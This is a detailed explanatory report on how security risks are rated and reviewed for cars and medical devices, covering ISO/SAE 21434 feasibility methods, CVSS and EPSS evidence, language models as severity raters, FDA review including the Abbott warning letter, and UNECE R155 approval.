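| Impact | The attack affects only the unit touched | The attack extends to other units or defeats a protection that others rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Written reasons | Written reasons |
| Moderate | Written reasons | Evaluation summary |
| Major or severe | Evaluation summary | Test results |

An evaluation summary can come from the supplier or a third party, but it has to cover the component as the carmaker uses it. Test results have to come from hardware like the production version, and the carmaker's team must be able to review them. Once someone publishes an attack on a similar component, the carmaker needs test results where a summary would otherwise have been enough. A description of the countermeasures never counts as evidence, because published evaluations have found countermeasures that added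 little protection or leaked information themselves.

Breier and Hou apply the rule to a hypothetical but typical gateway, the control unit that passes messages between a vehicle's internal networks. Its security module holds keys unique to each vehicle, and their theft would have a severe impact. The supplier's evaluation summary supports rating an attack as taking up to six months and requiring expert skill, so the total is 27 and the risk value is 2. Without the summary, the module would score 8 and have a risk value of 5, the highest possible. The supplier could not lower that value just by stating that the module contains countermeasures.

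The manufacturer therefore has to pay for evidence, change the design, or accept a high risk value for hardware that may be sound. Before any testing, it has to list its secret keys and the security decisions each unit makes, and check whether the debug ports are closed on every production variant.

Breier and Hou do not estimate these costs. Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, lists common complaints that independent security evaluation is slow and expensive, is hard to extend to the variety of parts in a car, and can expose a supplier's intellectual property. A vehicle has roughly 140 to 200 control units, according to Ebrahimi and colleagues, so a carmaker could not evaluate them all against every physical attack. Carmakers also depend on chip makers for much of the evidence. Wooderson notes that companies along the supply chain could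 share the cost by building on evaluations of individual components.

Redesigning a component can be cheaper than proving it secure. In the gateway example, all vehicles of the same type share one secret for authorizing diagnostic access. Even after closing the debug port, the carmaker would need two evaluations to show that the secret was safe. Breier and Hou replace the secret with certificates, so the gateway holds only a public key and a thief has no secret to extract.

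Seven of the example's eight attack paths need physical access, and five of those seven lead to an evaluation or a design change. Under the CVSS-based or attack-vector method, none of the seven would have a risk value above 2. The rule may be too strict, because a supplier with a resistant chip but no money for an evaluation gets the same rating as one with a weak chip. Breier and Hou acknowledge that their ten successful attacks cannot reveal this kind of error, and that finding it would require studying real production assessments.

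### Whether companies should choose the method

Powley compared the three methods in 2020, when the standard was still a draft. According to Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, Powley found the methods neither equivalent nor interchangeable, so a company that chose the wrong one could base its decisions on misleading ratings. Costantino and colleagues report in their comparison with R155 that Powley also wanted further research into which method comes closest to the real feasibility of attacks. The published standard kept all three methods. In 2025, Röttgermann and colleagues still expected the three to hardly ever give the same ratings, although a company could use any of them and conform.

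In the speed limiter example, the choice of method can change what a carmaker does. An attacker can compromise a control unit remotely or connect physically to the internal network. The table combines the earlier attack-potential totals with the CVSS calculation for a remote attack under special circumstances. It uses the HEAVENS 2.0 matrix for major impact.

| Method | Remote path | Physical path | Risk value now | Risk value once the remote path is closed |
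|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | High | Very low | 5 | 2 |
| CVSS | Medium (2.22) | Very low (at most 0.91) | 4 | 2 |
| Attack potential | Medium (18) | Low (21) | 4 | 3 |

Under all three methods, the carmaker would have to deal with the remote path. If it accepts values of 1 and 2, it could stop there under the CVSS-based or attack-vector method, but under the attack potential method it would still have to protect the internal network.

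One argument for letting companies choose a method is that their teams have different information. A team with only a block diagram can pick an attack vector but would have to guess most of an attack-potential score. A team handling a published software flaw may already have its CVSS values. The standard also has to work for chip designers, software suppliers and carmakers, whose products differ widely. ISO/SAE deliberately avoid prescribing particular technologies or solutions.

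A single compulsory method would not make ratings uniform either, because manufacturers could still apply the same scoring table to different lists of attacks. Costantino and colleagues imagine two manufacturers that use the same method on the same tire-pressure sensor. One rates the probability of an attack as low, and the other rates it as medium because it also considers eavesdropping. Both could comply with the standard.

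Still, Costantino and colleagues rate the harm from leaving the choice of method open as both likely and serious, because companies may adopt solutions whose reliability nobody checks. They suggest common approaches for each part of the vehicle, such as the chassis or the powertrain. In *PSP Framework*, Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) question whether feasibility models from information technology suit vehicles.

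For physical attacks, the CVSS-based and attack-vector methods cannot distinguish a weak product from a strong one, which makes letting companies choose their rating method harder to defend. A company could use the attack-vector method for a first pass and switch to attack potential wherever a physical attack could cause major damage. Breier and Hou recommend a similar switch for every hardware attack that requires more than a written justification under their rule.

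### Setting a target for feasibility

Carmakers also need a way to tell suppliers how much resistance to attack they want. Since November 2022, ISO and SAE have been working on ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which covers assurance levels and *targeted attack feasibility*. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, describes this target as the feasibility rating a company wants once its security controls are in place. For example, a carmaker could ask for "low or below" on a braking component and let the supplier decide how to achieve it.

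The document is a publicly available specification, which stays valid for three years and can be extended once for three more. In December 2025, Wooderson expected publication in early 2026. DIN, the German standards body, still lists a draft dated July 2026 (*ISO/SAE DPAS 8475*, 2026), and Breier and Hou describe it as under publication.

The targets will probably not be binding, since both Wooderson and GlobalPlatform (2025) place them in an informative annex. A carmaker that uses them will have to name the rating method and say whether the target applies to a first attacker or a follower. If the carmaker asks for "low or below" and the supplier uses the attack-vector method, an open debug port meets the target without any added protection.

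## Whether raters agree and ratings predict attacks

A carmaker that asks a supplier for ratings of "low or below" assumes that both companies would rate the same attack the same way, and that attackers carry out low-rated attacks less often than high-rated ones. These assumptions need separate evidence, because analysts could agree on every rating and still be wrong about which attacks to expect. Most of the evidence on both assumptions is about CVSS scores for ordinary software, because the scores are public and many companies use them.

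### FDA's two pilots

Before FDA qualified MITRE's rubric in 2020, MITRE tested it in two pilots with four manufacturers. In the first, two infusion pump makers scored vulnerabilities from their own pumps, plus one or two theoretical ones, first with their usual version of CVSS and then with the rubric. The second pilot added two manufacturers whose products included insulin pumps, heart implants and dialysis machines. Altogether, the teams scored seven actual and seven theoretical vulnerabilities.

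As a baseline, MITRE compared the CVSS values that two US government sources, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and ICS-CERT, had given to the same medical device vulnerabilities. The two sources gave identical values for all eight basic factors only about 37% of the time. Four of those factors measure how easy an attack is, and the sources agreed on user interaction in 95% of cases, attack vector in 82%, privileges in 80% and attack complexity in 76%. They therefore matched on all four in between about 37% and 76% of cases.

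In the second pilot, two teams from the same manufacturer independently scored the same vulnerability with the rubric. This happened three times.

| Team 1 | Team 2 | Level, both teams | Factor on which they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 5.8 | Medium | Privileges required |
| 8.2 | 8.0 | High | Confidentiality impact |
| 7.5 | 8.3 | High | Probably scope |

For the third vulnerability, FDA prints different scores for the two teams but identical factor values, which cannot produce different scores. The CVSS formula gives 8.3 if the second team chose a changed scope, so the printed values probably contain a mistake.

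FDA considered this a good level of consistency compared with the baseline. No pair of teams differed on more than one factor, while NVD and ICS-CERT differed on two or more about 40% of the time. But unlike NVD and ICS-CERT, the teams worked for the same company and knew the same product. No teams scored the vulnerabilities independently without the rubric, so the pilot cannot separate the rubric's effect from that of shared knowledge. Three matches are also weak evidence, because two teams that chose the same level only half the time would still match three times in a row in one trial out of eight.

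The comparison with expert judgment covered six vulnerabilities that manufacturers had already scored. Under the rubric, three kept their level, two fell and one rose. The one that rose went from 5.3 to 8.0, because the original team had considered only the effects claimed by the researcher who reported the flaw. Another fell from 4.9 to 2.4 because the team lowered the scope and the confidentiality impact, even though it also decided the attack was easier than it first thought and changed attack complexity from high to low.

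Whenever the scores differed, the participants thought the rubric's were more accurate. But the participants were the manufacturers' own experts, and nobody outside the companies checked their answers. At FDA's 2019 panel on threat modeling, a slide giving a manufacturer's perspective included the question of whether a scoring tool would offer "more precision than accuracy". The pilots provided little evidence either way. FDA called the data "thin" but concluded that the benefits of qualifying the rubric greatly outweighed the risks. It hoped that less variation between raters would mean fewer disputes in which it had to intervene.

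### Professionals scoring the same flaws

A larger test shows how much trained people can disagree. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four vulnerabilities each. The table gives approximate results for the factors the researchers examined.

| Vulnerability | Factor | How the raters split |
|---|---|---|
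| Browser flaw that a malicious download triggers | Attack vector | Network 70%, local 30% |
| Document reader flaw that a malformed file triggers | Attack vector | Local 60%, network 40% |
| Interception of a connection | Attack vector | Network 60%, adjacent nearly 30% |
| Malicious code in a link the victim clicks | User interaction | Required 76% |
| Malicious code stored on a page the victim visits | User interaction | Required 58% |
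| Five vulnerabilities, each scored for scope | Scope | Unchanged 60%, changed 40% |

Raters who disagreed about the document reader usually understood the attack the same way. The file arrives by email, which suggests "network", but it does its damage through a program on the victim's computer, which suggests "local". The official guidance covers such cases but is spread across several documents, and about 30% of the participants had never read any of them.

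Attack vector and user interaction are two of the four factors in the CVSS-based method for vehicles, so the same disagreement could change a feasibility rating. Suppose an attack requires a driver to open a malicious media file on the car's display but needs no privileges or special circumstances. An engineer who chooses "network" as the attack vector gets an exploitability value of 2.84, or medium feasibility, and one who chooses "local" gets 1.83, or low. Under the attack-vector method, the first engineer would rate feasibility high and the second would still rate it low. If the impact is severe, the risk values under this method would be 5 and 3.

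Wunder and colleagues chose factors and vulnerabilities that experts said caused arguments, so everyday disagreement is probably lower than they found. However, they also summarize an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi that mostly used randomly selected vulnerabilities, and 38% of its participants' ratings still differed in severity from NVD's.

Raters also disagree with their own earlier scores. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original vulnerabilities. They changed the severity level in 51 of 118 cases, or 43%, and 68% of these participants changed at least one. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy in the main survey, although an earlier study by Allodi and colleagues had found that experience helped. People who consulted the CVSS documents while scoring scored more accurately.

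One participant admitted to choosing "physical" as the attack vector just to force a low score, because the flaw did not seem serious. A manufacturer that wants a verdict of "controlled" could also choose its answers to get that result, and a reviewer who saw only the score would not notice. The rubric's extended vector makes this harder to hide because it records the answer to each question.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, reports better agreement. Eight raters worked through two practice examples, then applied a detailed rubric that included the factors from CVSS 4.0. Pairs of raters chose the same severity level 92% of the time. The practice and shared rubric may explain this result, but there was no comparison group without them. Agreement on a broad severity level is also easier to reach than agreement on every factor, and the 92%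 figure is not corrected for matches expected by chance.

A company can also combine several opinions. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts ranked attack methods. Their individual opinions varied widely, but averages were more consistent. Averaging works better when raters disagree in their judgments than when they define terms differently. If half of a team thinks an emailed file is a network attack and half thinks it is a local one, their average score describes neither kind of attack.

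No published study seems to have measured how often vehicle analysts agree on feasibility ratings. Suppliers have complained that analysts interpret the window of opportunity differently, but they base this on experience rather than a controlled comparison. Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies*, examined 23 publications on vehicle methods for how subjective the experts' scoring was, not how often two experts agree. Breier and Hou acknowledge in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that they have not measured consistency between analysts either. They expect their decision rule to improve it, but leave a test with independent teams to future work. The evidence from CVSS gives little reason to assume that such teams would agree, especially because attack potential requires them to estimate months of work on a product that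 may not exist yet.

### Language models as raters

Language models can score far more vulnerabilities than people can, but their accuracy depends on the information they use. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) compares two ways of scoring flaws in a practice network. CVSS scores that software calculated from evidence of what an automated attack had achieved differed from experts' scores by an average of 0.12 points. The average difference was 0.74 points when a model assigned scores according to the general type of flaw, and four findings were two severity levels away from the experts' rating.

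A persuasive description can also mislead a model. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tests models on reports from bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. From one report, a model inferred that an attacker could take over an account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the same report separated the reporter's claims from the observed effects, the model scored it 4.2, closer to NVD's score. In the rubric pilots, by contrast, one manufacturer relied on the researcher's claims and scored its vulnerability too low.

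Training a small language model to rate severity helps, though perhaps less than expected. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), an untrained model wrote the correct severity level for 20.8% of 2,000 vulnerabilities. Calculating the level from the factor values it had written raised this to 43.5%. With training, the figure was 69.6%, compared with 65.3% for a much simpler method based on word frequencies. The model's written score matched its own factor values only 3.4% of the time. Without training, the written scores were closer to the official ones than scores calculated from the factors were. A reviewer who checked the factors would therefore learn little about where the score came from.

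Asking a second model gives little protection against scoring errors. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, had five general-purpose models score more than 31,000 vulnerabilities. The models mis-scored many of the same vulnerabilities, and combining their answers improved the results only slightly.

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* compares a language-model tool called DefenseWeaver with seven experts. The experts graded attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible paths to an attacker's goal. They gave DefenseWeaver's trees an average of 3.62 out of 4 for logic and 2.73 for novelty, and gave their own trees 3.43 and 1.33. The tool also rates the feasibility of each step, but the experts did not grade those ratings.

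### Forecasting which vulnerabilities attackers will use

Even consistent ratings would be of limited use if attackers ignored the highest-scoring vulnerabilities. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published software vulnerability within the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, publishes new EPSS scores every day.

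*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses 1,477 variables. Of these, 1,096 identify the vendor, 188 identify the type of weakness, 147 identify keywords in the flaw's description, and 15 come from CVSS. The rest include whether attack code is public, whether hacking tools can detect the flaw, how often people mention it on Twitter, and how old it is.

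The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a machine-learning model to learn which combinations of variables tend to precede exploitation. Its evidence of exploitation comes from intrusion detection systems and honeypots (decoy computers that record attacks). From July 2016 to December 2022, these sources recorded attacks on 12,243 of 192,035 published vulnerabilities, or 6.4%. They detect both successful and failed attempts, so EPSS forecasts something close to the attempt rate, which an exploitability rating mostly leaves out.

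Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares EPSS v4 with a common rule of fixing every vulnerability that scores 7 or higher on CVSS. A company following that rule would fix 50.7% of all scored vulnerabilities and cover 74.6% of those that attackers used in the next 30 days. With EPSS, it could cover about the same share by fixing only 6%. Fixing a random 50.7% would cover about 50.7% of the exploited vulnerabilities, and a random 6% about 6%, so the CVSS rule does about 1.5 times as well as chance and EPSS about 12 times as well. Empirical Security develops EPSS and sells support for it, but an independent test also found an advantage, though a less reliable one.

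In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores that each vulnerability had 30 days after publication. They took the top 5% under each system and counted how many in each group entered the federal catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities within the following 180 days. They left out vulnerabilities already in the catalog.

| | Published 17 March to December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
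|---|---|---|
| Selected by each system | 1,919 of 38,368 | 758 of 15,141 |
| Later added to the catalog | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by CVSS (range with other tie-breaks) | 5 (3 to 9) | 4 (1 to 5) |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

A random selection would have caught about two of the 40 vulnerabilities in the 2025 group. EPSS clearly did better than CVSS in that group, but the 2026 group is too small to show which is better.

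The ranges show how little CVSS distinguishes between serious vulnerabilities. So many scored 9.8 that a company with limited staff would have chosen most of its work by publication date. In the 2025 selection, a tie-breaking rule that put older vulnerabilities first filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places.

EPSS scores can also rise late. One vulnerability published in December 2025 had an EPSS probability of 3.5% after a week and 63.8% after a month, and it entered the catalog in March 2026. Its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 over the same three weeks, but only because Martinuz and Ceravolo switched to NVD's score once it appeared. *FORGE* (2026) cites research by Parla showing that EPSS scores are often low or missing when severe vulnerabilities enter the catalog.

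Both comparisons used EPSS version 4. FIRST began publishing version 5 on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well a model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing about 0.025.

None of these results directly tests an exploitability rating. The comparisons used the full CVSS score, which FIRST designed to measure severity and which includes the consequences of an attack. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) describes a comparison of four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities. Only five of the vulnerabilities appeared in every system's top 100. The systems measure different things, so their lists should differ, but a manufacturer still has to choose which one to follow.

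The closest vehicle evidence concerns whether attacks work, not whether anyone attempts them. The DefenseWeaver paper reports testing attack paths on four cars and confirming 11, although in two of those the testers connected to a debug port but could not read the software behind it. The testers considered only paths that the tool rated medium or higher, so the results cannot show whether the paths it rated low were really harder.

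### Why the forecasts stop at published vulnerabilities

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses historical data and modelling to forecast which published software flaws will be exploited, and its forecasts are much better than chance. FDA's 2026 statement that historical data and modelling cannot be used to estimate the likelihood of an incident is therefore too broad. A pump maker could use EPSS to decide which published flaws in the pump's operating system to patch first.

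EPSS now scores only published vulnerabilities with a public identifier, so the pump maker cannot use it for unpublished flaws. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the first version fitted in a spreadsheet, so a company could use it to score a flaw that nobody else knew about. Later versions are more accurate but depend on data that the developers collect centrally about published flaws. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST does not release the data or code, so a manufacturer cannot adapt the model to its own unpublished findings.

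Even with the code, the manufacturer would have little to enter before a pump goes on sale, because there is no public attack code for the pump's own software, nobody discusses its flaws online, and no sensor has detected an attack on it. The manufacturer could enter the type of weakness and the CVSS factors only for known flaws, and those would only describe how a flaw works, as an exploitability rating already does.

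Thirty days is also too short a time scale for design decisions. A pump that stays in service for 15 years goes through about 182 periods of 30 days. If the chance of exploitation were a constant 0.1% per period, the chance of at least one exploitation over the pump's life would be about 17%. At 1% per period, it would be about 84%. A team choosing this month's patches could ignore either 30-day chance, but the difference over the pump's life would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to include a service port. The 30-day chance would not stay constant, as the jump from 3.5% to 63.8% shows.

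EPSS also estimates whether anyone will exploit the vulnerability anywhere. It doesn't account for a particular hospital's defenses or what the attack would do to a patient. A manufacturer that used it would still have to estimate how likely an attack on its pumps was to succeed and cause injury.

### How AI tools make ratings out of date

An attack-potential rating depends on how much time and skill an attack takes, and AI tools can reduce both. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI was making attacks faster and cheaper. An engineer updating a rating also needs to know which part of an attack has become faster.

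DefenseWeaver produced an attack tree in an average of 0.43 minutes, while the human experts took 36 minutes. An attacker could save the same time when planning, but this would not change the rating, because the shortest level for elapsed time is "up to one day". The rating changes only if a tool shortens the slow stages, such as finding a vulnerability and developing a working attack.

The table shows how large that change could be for Attack D from Breier and Hou's comparison. That attack took the first attacker up to six months. The table assumes, for illustration, that an AI tool lets a proficient attacker do the work instead of an expert, cuts the time to a month, or does both.

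| Effect of the tool | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 6 | 4 | 27 | Very low |
| Less skill needed | 17 | 3 | 4 | 24 | Low |
| Less time needed | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 | Medium |
| Less of both | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | High |

Time matters more than skill here because the points rise steeply after one month. Knowledge of the item could also become less of an obstacle if a tool can recover information from the item's software that an attacker would otherwise need confidential documents to learn. Software tools do less to reduce the other two factors, because the attacker still has to obtain the laboratory equipment and get access to the part.

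The tool makes less difference for a follower. A follower with unlimited access already has a high rating for attack D. A follower who has to remove and replace the part unnoticed scores 21. If the attack needed less skill, this score would fall to 18, which is a medium rating. Carmakers that rate the follower therefore have less to revise when tools improve than those that rate the first attacker.

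The CVSS-based and attack-vector ratings would not change as attackers improve, because neither includes time or skill. CVSS defines attack complexity by conditions outside the attacker's control, not by the attacker's skill. MITRE's rubric already assumes that the attacker has any tool that automates the attack.

The exception is exploit code maturity. If an AI tool produced a working demonstration of the forged infusion rate, the attack code would no longer be rated "unproven", and the score would rise from 6.9 (medium) to 7.1 (high) without any change to the pump.

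Forecasts also become outdated. Empirical Security reports that the accuracy of EPSS version 3 declined slightly over two years, before version 4 replaced it. The developers can detect such a decline because they record new attacks every month and can compare them with the predictions. But a carmaker has no comparable record for its feasibility ratings, so it has to decide in advance what should prompt a reassessment. The points for each factor can help it decide. In attack D, 23 of the first attacker's 27 points come from time and expertise, so a tool that reduced the need for either would be a reason to rate the attack again.

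## How FDA and vehicle approval authorities judge the ratings

Pump makers and carmakers rate their own products, and a low rating can spare them a redesign or an expensive test. FDA and the vehicle approval authorities check those ratings before a product goes on sale. Neither requires all manufacturers to use the same scale or stay below the same level of risk, so reviewers have to judge whether the manufacturer's reasons and evidence support each rating.

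### What an FDA reviewer can check

In its 2026 guidance, FDA recommends that manufacturers submit several records that reviewers can use to check a rating. The table applies them to the infusion pump whose maker added a signature check and a nurse's button to stop forged rates.

| What FDA asks for | What a reviewer can check on the pump |
|---|---|
| The scoring method, before and after controls | Whether exploitability fell because of the signature and the button, or because the maker scored the threat differently the second time |
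| The criteria for accepting risks | Whether the maker accepts low exploitability with catastrophic harm for every threat, or made an exception for this one |
| The method for transferring security risks into the safety assessment | Whether the safety file includes an overdose caused by an intruder, and a treatment delayed by the button |
| Links between the threat model, risk assessment, software inventory and tests | Whether anyone tested the controls that earned the lower rating |

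Transferring a security risk to the safety file is awkward because the two assessments rate likelihood on different scales. Severity carries over directly, since a fatal overdose is catastrophic in both files, but the safety file needs a probability, and "low exploitability" can't be converted to a probability. The pump maker could set the probability to 1, or enter the overdose in the safety file and refer to the security verdict. FDA wants to see the method but lets the manufacturer choose it.

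FDA expects more evidence when the risk is higher. In its example, a simple thermometer with no connections may need only a few security controls and a short description of its design. FDA expects much more for a thermometer that feeds its readings into a system that controls a patient's treatment. The manufacturer's own risk assessment therefore also affects how much material the reviewer receives.

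FDA limits this influence by listing eight categories of control, including authentication, cryptography and event logging. It recommends that manufacturers submit the requirements for each category, with evidence that the controls exist and work. A manufacturer that uses other controls should trace each one to the risk it addresses.

Companies with products already in use can also submit records of how they have handled vulnerabilities. FDA suggests tracking the share of known vulnerabilities fixed, how long each fix took, and how long it then took to reach devices in hospitals. If a pump maker justifies a low rating by promising to patch new flaws within 30 days, but its records show an average of 200 days, the reviewer has a reason to question the rating.

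Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA considers the cybersecurity controls in that review, but it does not decide whether the manufacturer follows the quality management rules. Inspectors can check compliance with those rules later, using internal records that the premarket reviewer may not have seen.

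### The Abbott warning letter

An inspection of this kind led FDA to reject a company's security ratings in 2017. Inspectors spent part of February at the California site of Abbott's St. Jude Medical business, which made implantable defibrillators and Merlin@home, a home monitor that communicates with them. The resulting warning letter, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686* (2017), covers both cybersecurity and a battery defect.

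| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2014 | An outside assessor hired by the company reports on the security of its devices |
| 21 May 2014 | The company updates its risk assessment for Merlin@home |
| 2 April 2015 | The company issues another updated cybersecurity risk assessment |
| 25 August 2016 | A further third-party report describes security problems |
| 7 December 2016 | The company begins a pilot release of new Merlin@home software |
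| 9 January 2017 | It releases the software in full |
| 7 February 2017 | It approves the formal request for corrective action, on the day the inspection begins |
| 12 April 2017 | FDA sends the warning letter |

In 2014, the outside assessor concluded that the company had not adequately controlled several risks. The company updated its risk assessments but did not accurately reflect these findings in the ratings. This made the risks remaining after its controls appear acceptable.

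The assessor had also identified a universal unlock code, hardcoded in the implants' software, as an exploitable hazard. The company had listed the code as a safety control because it allowed communication with an implant in an emergency. Under its own procedure, the company had to check whether each control created a new hazard, but it never listed the code as a hazard and so never properly estimated the risk.

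A doctor treating an unconscious patient may need immediate access to the implant, and a code that works on every device provides it. An intruder who learns the code gets the same access, but removing the code could endanger patients in emergencies. FDA objected that the company had assessed only the code's benefit.

FDA found a related gap in the testing. The company required the monitor to open its network ports only to authorized interfaces. Its testers confirmed that the ports opened for an authorized interface, but their procedures did not require them to check that the ports stayed closed to an unauthorized one. A pump maker would make the same mistake if it tested that the pump accepts signed rates but not that it rejects forged ones.

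After the 2016 report, the company revised its risk assessment and released new software outside its formal process for corrective action. It therefore had not confirmed that anyone had fully investigated the root cause, or that the new software worked without adversely affecting the device. FDA judged its response on this point inadequate. FDA could not yet judge the response on the 2014 findings and the port testing, because the company had described its corrections but provided no evidence that it had made them.

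The battery defect shows that a company can understate a risk even when it has failures to count. The supplier had found evidence that clusters of lithium were causing short circuits and draining batteries early. The company recorded these cases as "unconfirmed" and left them out when it evaluated the risk, so it underestimated how often the hazard occurred. In November 2014 it told its managers and medical advisers that the clusters had caused no serious injuries or deaths, although in August it had finished examining a device linked to a patient's death. Using probability instead of exploitability would not, by itself, have prevented either problem.

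FDA compared the company's ratings with an outside report the company already had and with the company's own procedures. It did not object to the scoring method or state what the ratings should have been. Without the outside report, inspectors would have had much less to compare the ratings with. Even with it, the warning letter came just over three years after the report.

The letter gave the company 15 business days to respond. FDA warned of possible product seizures, court orders and fines, and said it would not approve related applications for devices in the highest risk class until the company corrected the violations. FDA based the security findings on general rules for design and corrective action, which it largely replaced in February 2026 with the international quality standard ISO 13485. FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar, so a manufacturer that ignored an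 outside report today would probably still be in violation.

### What a vehicle authority must verify

Under R155, a carmaker needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning the processes it uses to find and handle risks, and an approval for the vehicle type. The certificate lasts up to three years. *Cyber Security Approval Criteria* (2024) identifies the threat analysis and risk assessment as the basis for the type approval.

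UNECE requires the authority or its technical service to check documents showing that the carmaker has assessed the risks, tested the vehicle and built in appropriate protections. The documents must also cover supplier risks and the vehicle's ability to detect attacks and record data about them. The carmaker can keep some supporting material on its own premises but must open it to inspection.

The authority or technical service, alone or with the carmaker, must then test a vehicle of the type to confirm that it has the documented protections. It tests a sample of them, and UNECE wants that sample to focus on risks the assessment rated high, though not exclusively. A low rating therefore makes it less likely that anyone will test whether it was right. If a carmaker rates every physical attack very low, as two of the standard's example methods do, an open debug port may be left unprotected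 and untested.

The authority must refuse approval in any of these cases:

- The carmaker did not carry out an exhaustive risk assessment or did not consider all the threats on UNECE's list.
- It did not protect the vehicle against the risks it identified, or its protections were not proportionate.
- It did not adequately secure any parts of the vehicle set aside for software or services added after sale.
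- It did not test its protections sufficiently.
- It did not give the authority enough information to assess the vehicle.

The carmaker's duty to protect the vehicle depends on its own assessment, but UNECE also lists measures to counter the threats in its annex. If a listed measure is relevant to a risk the carmaker has identified, the carmaker must use it, or another appropriate measure if the listed one is insufficient. It cannot leave an identified risk untreated just because it prefers a different scoring method.

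Authorities and technical services need staff with both cybersecurity skills and knowledge of vehicle risk assessment. After approval, the carmaker reports at least once a year on new attacks and whether its protections still work. If its reports or its response to a problem are insufficient, the authority can withdraw the management-system certificate, and the vehicle may then lose its approval.

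### How Italy scores a carmaker's evidence

Italy's approval authority published its methods in July 2022, drawing on UNECE's official interpretation document. The authority audits the management system, while a technical service assesses the vehicle. Reviewers give each requirement 2, 1 or 0 points and calculate the average. These points measure how well the carmaker meets R155, not how risky the vehicle is.

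| Result | Management system | Vehicle type |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Average of at least 1.7 and no zeros | Average of at least 1.7 and no zeros |
| Pass with reservations, followed by a second audit | Average from 1.4 to just under 1.7 and no zeros | Not available |
| Fail | Average below 1.4, or any zero | Average below 1.7, or any zero |

The vehicle checklist has eight requirements. A carmaker that scores the full two points on six of them and one point on each of the other two averages 14/8 = 1.75 and passes. With a third score of 1, the average falls to 13/8 = 1.63 and it fails. A vehicle could therefore pass with only one point for its risk assessment and one for its protections, if it got full marks on the other six requirements and the repeated tests went well.

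Reviewers look at how the carmaker reached its ratings. They should mark the risk assessment process as unfulfilled if it lacks clearly defined assumptions, if the carmaker does it only once, or if the resulting security requirements are arbitrary. They can accept either the feasibility or the likelihood of each attack path, so a carmaker could use probability, which ISO/SAE 21434 leaves out. The remaining risk has to fall within the carmaker's own stated tolerance, though the carmaker can describe cases in which it would accept a justification for exceeding it.

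To meet the requirement in full, the carmaker should also be able to show that its process for categorizing risks is repeatable. This is hard to do if reviewers take the condition literally, because even experienced CVSS users often change their own ratings when they score a flaw again. A carmaker could test its process by having two teams rate the same attack paths independently, but Italy's criteria do not require this.

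A carmaker can rate a threat on UNECE's list as "not relevant" or a negligible risk, then argue that the vehicle needs no protection against it. Reviewers can ask for the reasoning. They are also supposed to reject a testing process that accepts vendors' claims without checking them or assumes a product is secure because nobody has reported a problem. A supplier's statement that its chip resists attack should therefore not be enough, though the criteria do not specify what evidence would be.

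The technical service has little time to check all this. Its team consists of a manager, a cybersecurity expert and a type approval expert, or two people if one is qualified for two roles. The manager and the cybersecurity expert each need five years' experience in a technical service and a course of at least 40 hours on R155 and ISO/SAE 21434. The team has at most three days to review the documents, three for the on-site assessment and two to repeat tests. A vehicle can have 140 control units, so three eight-hour days would give each reviewer about ten minutes per unit.

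The service must therefore choose what to examine closely. It picks some of the physical tests that the carmaker or an accredited laboratory has already done and watches someone repeat them, normally with help from outside experts. Repeating a test can reveal a false or careless report, but is less likely to reveal an attack path that the carmaker never thought to test.

### How authorities compare their methods

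Countries that apply R155 recognize approvals granted by one another's authorities. If one authority were more lenient than the rest, a carmaker could seek approval there and sell the vehicle in all of these countries. UNECE tries to prevent this by making authorities share their methods.

1. At least 14 days before first granting an approval under a given method, an authority uploads the method to a secure database called DETA. It has to explain the minimum performance it expects for each requirement and how it checks this.
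2. Other authorities have 14 days to comment.
3. If the authority cannot take a comment into account, the authorities involved seek clarification, and a UNECE working party agrees on a common interpretation that all of them must follow.
4. Within 14 days of granting an approval, the authority uploads the approval and supporting documents. Other countries can study them and raise a dispute.

This procedure covers how authorities judge carmakers, not how carmakers score attacks. Two authorities could use the same pass marks and still approve vehicles with different levels of protection, because each carmaker chooses how much risk to accept.

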